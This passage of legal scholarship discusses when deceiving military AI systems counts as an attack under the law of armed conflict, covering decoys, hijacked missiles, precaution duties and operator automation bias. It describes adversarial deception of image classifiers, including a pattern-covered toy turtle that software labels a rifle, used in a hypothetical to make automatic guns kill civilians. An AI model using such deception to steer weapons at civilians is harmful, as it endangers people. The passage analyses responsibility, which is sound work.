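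Boothby reaches a similar preliminary view about missiles in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). A state probably becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an incoming missile and uses it to cause harm, but probably not if it only pushes the missile off course without choosing a new target. Boothby expects many cases between these two to be difficult.

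Kwik would put more weight on what the deceiver knew and wanted. In Kwik's hypothetical case, an occupying army guards a town with automatic guns. Its enemy gives the townspeople toy turtles with a pattern that makes the guns' software misidentify them as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of people. The deceiver never controls the guns but wants them to kill civilians, so Kwik treats handing out the turtles as an attack on civilians, which the treaty forbids. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have made such a turtle, which Google's image classifier consistently labelled a rifle.

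The turtle case is one of five categories in Kwik's proposed framework for deciding when deceiving an AI system counts as an attack. It is persuasive when the deceiver wants civilians to die. An army that sets up a decoy to save its own launcher usually doesn't want that, so whether the decoy counts as an attack depends more on how foreseeable civilian deaths were.

### The deceiver's duties and the attacker's

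The treaty requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks. They must also, as far as feasible, protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. How these duties apply to decoys is less settled. According to Corn, the Oslo Manual suggests that a deceiver may breach the general duty of precaution if harm to civilians is foreseeable. However, the manual's passage on foreseeability concerns hackers who intend the enemy's weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately, so it gives limited support to a rule about ordinary decoys.

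Suppose an army can put a dummy launcher either beside a school or in an empty field. Enemy drones can see both sites equally well, and the army expects a missile to hit whichever it chooses. Putting the dummy beside the school would endanger the children without any military benefit. Although a decoy is lawful in itself, it is hard to see how that choice could be constant care. If the dummy would convince the enemy only beside the school, the army would have a military reason to put it there, but the danger to the children would be just as foreseeable.

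The attacker's duty is clearer. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They owe civilians this duty even if the deceiver breaks the law, because under the treaty one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations. Corn worries that treating the deceiver as being in control would arguably relieve the attacker of its duty to take precautions. But both sides can be in breach, so holding the deceiver responsible need not excuse an attacker who failed to check.

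What is feasible depends on the circumstances. If a detector labels a school bus as a missile launcher and the staff have ten minutes and access to the video, approving the strike without opening the video would be very hard to defend. If the supposed launcher appears ready to fire within seconds and a second sensor gives the same identification, an honest mistake may be lawful even though civilians die.

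An army's preparations also affect what its operators can check. Boothby asks whether planners know their tools' vulnerabilities and whether a tool shows when it is working badly. The treaty requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt, but a detector that always gives its best guess may leave the operator unaware of the doubt. Boothby therefore extends responsibility beyond commanders and operators to the people who design, buy, test and legally review the tools.

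Decision support systems complicate the deceiver's position because a person makes the final choice. Kwik asks whether the operator acted reasonably in following the corrupted advice, and how far the deceiver could foresee that the operator would follow it. Evidence that hurried people tend to accept a machine's answer is relevant to both questions. It makes the mistake easier to predict for the deceiver, but also for the army that gave the operator only seconds to decide.

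An operator who believed the false label would normally lack the intent and knowledge needed for a war crime, although the state could still be responsible for failing to take precautions. Commanders may be criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, but that doctrine does not easily cover a strike in which nobody on the attacking side intended a crime.
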